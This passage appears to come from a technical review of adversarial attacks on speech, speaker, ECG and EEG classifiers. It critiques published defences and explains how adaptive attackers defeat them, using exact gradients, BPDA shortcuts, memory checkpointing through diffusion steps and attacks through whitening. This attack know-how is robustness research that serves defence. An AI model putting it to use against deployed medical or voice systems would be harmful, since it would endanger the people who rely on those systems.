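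Some of that factor may reflect a weak attack on the mel version. Gradients through many rounds of Griffin-Lim can vanish or explode, and even at the highest cap only 31% of the transformed recordings gave the exact target phrase. An attacker could probably avoid differentiating through those rounds by treating the transformation as the identity on the spectrogram, instead of on the waveform, when computing gradients, because the rebuilt waveform has different phases but a similar mel spectrogram. The attacker would take the loss gradient with respect to the rebuilt waveform's spectrogram, apply it to the original's spectrogram, and pass it back exactly from there to the samples. Hussain and colleagues report no such test, but they point out that rebuilding the waveform distorts its mel features, which would limit how well the shortcut works.

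Their adaptive attack was also always targeted. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcription has an easier task, because any error will do if it appears both times. In tests where the attacker didn't know about the defence, universal perturbations that aim only to cause errors were the hardest to detect, with detection accuracy between 83% and 92%.

An earlier detector did worse. It compared the transcription of a recording's opening segment with the start of the full transcription. Hussain and colleagues report that Tramèr and colleagues fooled it every time by including opening segments of several lengths in the attack's loss.

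### A vocoder that BPDA could not break

In *WaveGuard*, using a better gradient changed the conclusion about two transformations. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, measured the same effect more directly by attacking learned defences with both approximate and exact gradients. They left out attacks that don't take the defence into account, because these make a defence look better than it is.

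One system uses log-mel features to identify which of 40 people is speaking. The most elaborate of its three defences is a vocoder that generates a new waveform from the recording's log-mel spectrogram. Because the vocoder was trained on unaltered speech, its output should resemble ordinary speech even if the input contains a perturbation. The second defence, a variational autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the spectrogram, which should discard small irregular details. The third, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the waveform and uses a classifier trained to tolerate it.

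The next table shows the percentage of recordings identified correctly. The attack repeats small FGSM steps on the waveform, which is PGD without a random start. The budget is the maximum change allowed to any sample (max norm), with samples between −1 and 1. The last column shows results for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

| Defence | Gradient | No attack | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
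|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder | BPDA | 98.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 56.1 |
| Autoencoder | Exact | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 50.2 |
| Vocoder | BPDA | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
| Smoothing | Exact | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | BPDA | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.2 |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
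| PGD training, budget 0.001 | Exact | 97.2 | 90.3 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| PGD training, budgets up to 0.01 | Exact | 75.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 30.3 |

The vocoder seems to be an effective defence when the attacker uses approximate gradients from BPDA, but with exact gradients, accuracy at a budget of 0.01 falls from 99.5% to 0.8%. Joshi and colleagues also attacked the vocoder with up to 100 steps and ten random starts, evidently using BPDA, and accuracy stayed above 99%, so putting more effort into the BPDA attack would not have revealed the weakness. Approximate gradients probably fail so badly because the vocoder rebuilds the phase, much as the mel transformation in *WaveGuard* does.

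Joshi and colleagues recommend smoothing followed by the vocoder, and report an average accuracy of 93% in their abstract, compared with 52% for the undefended system. That average is for attacks using BPDA, which approximates gradients. With exact gradients, the mean over the same twelve attack conditions is about 76%. At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was higher with smoothing alone (97.7%) than with smoothing and the vocoder (86.7%), so the vocoder contributed nothing against an attacker who could differentiate it.

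Smoothing needs a stronger test. Joshi and colleagues don't report averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise, and the attacks in the table apparently took only seven steps. When they ran 50 or 100 steps with BPDA against smoothing combined with the vocoder, accuracy fell to between 70% and 78%. A longer attack averages over the noise, so accuracy with smoothing alone might also fall below 97.7%.

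The noise is also loud, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1. The classifier still worked when choosing among 40 known speakers. Joshi and colleagues also tested speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Smoothing with half as much noise, followed by the vocoder, raised this rate from 2.2% to 21.3% on unaltered speech. Under attack at a budget of 0.01, the rate was 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

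Adversarial training protected the network better than the vocoder or the autoencoder did when the attacker had exact gradients. A network trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.001 identified 90.3% of recordings attacked at that budget, but its accuracy on unaltered speech fell by 2.8 points. Training against larger perturbations reduced accuracy on unaltered speech much more, by about a quarter for budgets up to 0.01.

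### Diffusion models and the memory problem

A diffusion model is a natural choice for cleaning a recording before classification, but attacking it with exact gradients takes a lot of memory. The backward pass needs the intermediate values from every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* used activation checkpointing to avoid running out of memory. The forward pass did not store the values computed inside the network at each step, and the backward pass recomputed them one step at a time. Memory use then hardly depends on the number of steps, but the amount of computation roughly doubles. The gradient stays the same, so a defender can't rely on the attacker running out of memory.

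They attacked the speech enhancer itself, with no classifier behind it. They wanted it to turn one person's noisy speech into a different sentence, and they scored the output by its word error rate against that sentence. They tested three enhancers built on the same kind of network. One predicted clean speech directly, one predicted a mask to multiply the input by, and one was a diffusion model with 25 steps. They ran 150 updates on each of 100 pairs of recordings.

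With no limit on the perturbation, the error rate was 2% for the direct enhancer and 47% for the diffusion model, although the perturbations used against the diffusion model were 8 dB louder. With an energy limit and a hearing model, the error rate was 20% for the direct enhancer and 80% for the diffusion model. The mask-based enhancer was only slightly harder to attack than the direct one.

The researchers attribute some of the diffusion model's resistance to the random noise it adds at each step. When they froze that noise, the error rate fell from 47% to 27%, meaning the attack worked better. But they don't report averaging gradients over several noise draws, and a stronger attack that did so might narrow the gap. Their explanation also fits poorly with the finding that a model trained with a higher maximum noise level was easier to attack (28%) and one with a lower level was harder (69%).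 More steps made the attack harder, with error rates of 22% for 15 steps and 57% for 35. This could reflect real robustness, or the difficulty of optimising through a longer chain in the same 150 updates.

These results may also overstate how well a diffusion model would protect a classifier. An attacker who wants an enhancer to output a different sentence must control its output throughout the recording, but making a classifier give the wrong label takes much less control. Incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps have already misled people testing image purifiers, so anyone who tests such a defence on audio, ECG or EEG should check the gradients first.

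### ECG networks that see different frequencies

In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) used filters to try to make the perturbation fool only one of several networks, rather than to remove it. They averaged the predictions of three networks and used two methods to make the networks rely on different features.

The first method, decorrelation, penalises each new network if a linear formula can predict its internal features from those of an earlier one. The penalty is −log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the formula explains, and it grows without limit as R² approaches 1. The second method, Fourier partitioning, splits the signal by frequency. The first network receives the whole ECG, and the other two receive it through complementary filters that together pass every frequency.

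Wiedeman and Wang tested the methods on the single-lead recordings that Han and colleagues had attacked in 2019. Accuracy on unaltered recordings was 85.6% with both methods and 83.8% with an ordinary set of three networks. Under PGD with a budget of 50, in the recordings' own units, accuracy was 54.5% with both methods, 10.9% with the ordinary set and 58.2% with adversarial training. At a budget of 100, it was 36.3% with both methods and 15.0% with adversarial training.

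However, Wiedeman and Wang computed every perturbation against the first network alone and then gave it to all three. In the split design, that network has no filter, so the gradient never passed through one. The experiment therefore measures how well a perturbation transfers from the first network to the other two, which is what the methods aim to reduce. An adaptive attacker would differentiate the average of the three predictions. This requires three backward passes instead of one, and the filters are linear, so their derivatives are exact. The published accuracies don't show how the design would perform against an attacker who knows it.

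Even against the transferred perturbations, the split networks were often confidently wrong. Wiedeman and Wang counted predictions as certain when the networks agreed closely enough, then measured how often those predictions were right. At a budget of 50, accuracy on them, averaged over all thresholds for certainty, was 28% for the two methods together and 61% for adversarial training. Wiedeman and Wang propose that doctors review only the uncertain recordings, so these confident errors would go unreviewed.

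The benefit was smaller on a second dataset, which had twelve leads and nine diagnoses. At a budget of 0.05, the two methods raised accuracy from 23.9% to 31.8%, without lowering it on unaltered recordings. Adversarial training reached 37.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%.

### Aligning EEG before adversarial training

Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered EEG too. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, suspected that differences between recording sessions were partly to blame. They therefore aligned each session before training. For a session with N trials, they averaged the covariance matrices and used the result to whiten every trial:

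$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} X_nX_n^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{X}_n = \bar{R}^{-1/2}X_n$$

After alignment, each session's average covariance matrix is the identity, so a classifier trained on one session fits the next one better. Chen and colleagues then trained three kinds of CNN on adversarial examples computed from the aligned trials.

The next table gives the accuracy of EEGNet, the smallest of the three, on two motor-imagery datasets. The test uses AutoAttack with a budget of 3% of the signal's standard deviation. The percentages in the first column are the budgets used in PGD training.

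| Training | Four classes, no attack | Four classes, attacked | Six classes, no attack | Six classes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 7.3% | 29.5% | 4.4% |
| Alignment only | 69.8% | 34.5% | 32.7% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training only, 1% | 56.0% | 33.7% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| Alignment and adversarial training, 1% | 73.3% | 51.1% | 41.0% | 12.2% |
| Alignment and adversarial training, 5% | 67.5% | 59.2% | 38.3% | 30.7% |

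Alignment alone is not a dependable defence, since it greatly improved accuracy under attack with four classes but reduced it with six. Combining alignment with adversarial training is more convincing, because it improved accuracy on unaltered trials in both datasets, whereas adversarial training alone lowered it slightly. The CERN researchers also saw a small gain on unaltered recordings when they trained on realistic noise. However, some of the combination's improvement under attack comes from its larger training budget of 5%, which Chen and colleagues didn't try without alignment. When both used a 1% budget, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone on the attacked six-class trials.

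The attacker in these tests knows the network but perturbs the trials after alignment, so the gradient doesn't pass through the whitening and the perturbation budget applies to whitened signals. Whitening strongly amplifies any pattern across the electrodes that accounts for very little of the EEG's variance.

Suppose the EEG has a standard deviation of 10 µV at each electrode but only 0.1 µV along one pattern across the electrodes. An attacker with a 3% budget at the electrodes can add 0.3 µV along that pattern. If the session's average covariance comes from unaltered trials, whitening turns this into a change of 3 standard deviations, 100 times the 0.03 allowed in the test. If the attacker perturbs every trial, the average covariance also grows and the change is about 0.95 standard deviations, still more than 30 times the tested budget.

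The trained networks wouldn't necessarily fail, since they may have learned to ignore such weak patterns. But the table doesn't show whether they would resist a perturbation at the electrodes. It also doesn't fairly compare aligned and unaligned networks, because the same percentage allows different changes to the recording. Alignment is a matrix multiplication, so an attacker could easily include it in the gradient.

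### Cost, audibility and transferred attacks

A defence that fails against a well-informed attacker may still stop less informed ones. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations made for the undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them up until their peaks were only 5 dB below the recording's. The LPC and mel detectors still classified 97% to 99% of recordings correctly, so extra loudness didn't make up for perturbations that weren't designed for the transformations.

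This protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know what kind of defence is in place. An attacker who suspects a mel detector can put one in front of a public recogniser and compute perturbations against both. Eisenhofer and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge, partly because earlier work had built working copies of hidden models. They also published Dompteur's code and trained models. Testing a defence with attacks transferred from a substitute model that lacks it therefore gives the most favourable result a defender can expect.

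Some transferred attacks are too weak to test a defence. Joshi and colleagues tried universal perturbations made for a different speaker-recognition network, and their undefended system still identified every recording correctly.

Most of the attacker's extra work has to be done only once. After someone writes a differentiable version of the defence, as Hussain and colleagues did for LPC and Griffin-Lim, the attacker can reuse it for every recording. The defender has to run the defence each time. On a server processor, DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds to transcribe an average recording. The mel transformation added 0.6 seconds and LPC added 0.8, and the system also had to transcribe the transformed recording.

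Making attacks audible is the most lasting benefit of these defences, if better attacks don't remove it, but it helps only if someone is listening. Even then, the listener may blame the noise on a poor connection, because the attacker's sentence is not intelligible in it. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe their work as a first step towards a recogniser that an attacker could fool only by making the hidden sentence intelligible to people. In a live brain-computer interface, usually no one inspects the signal before the software acts on it, so a larger perturbation protects the user only if the software checks for it.
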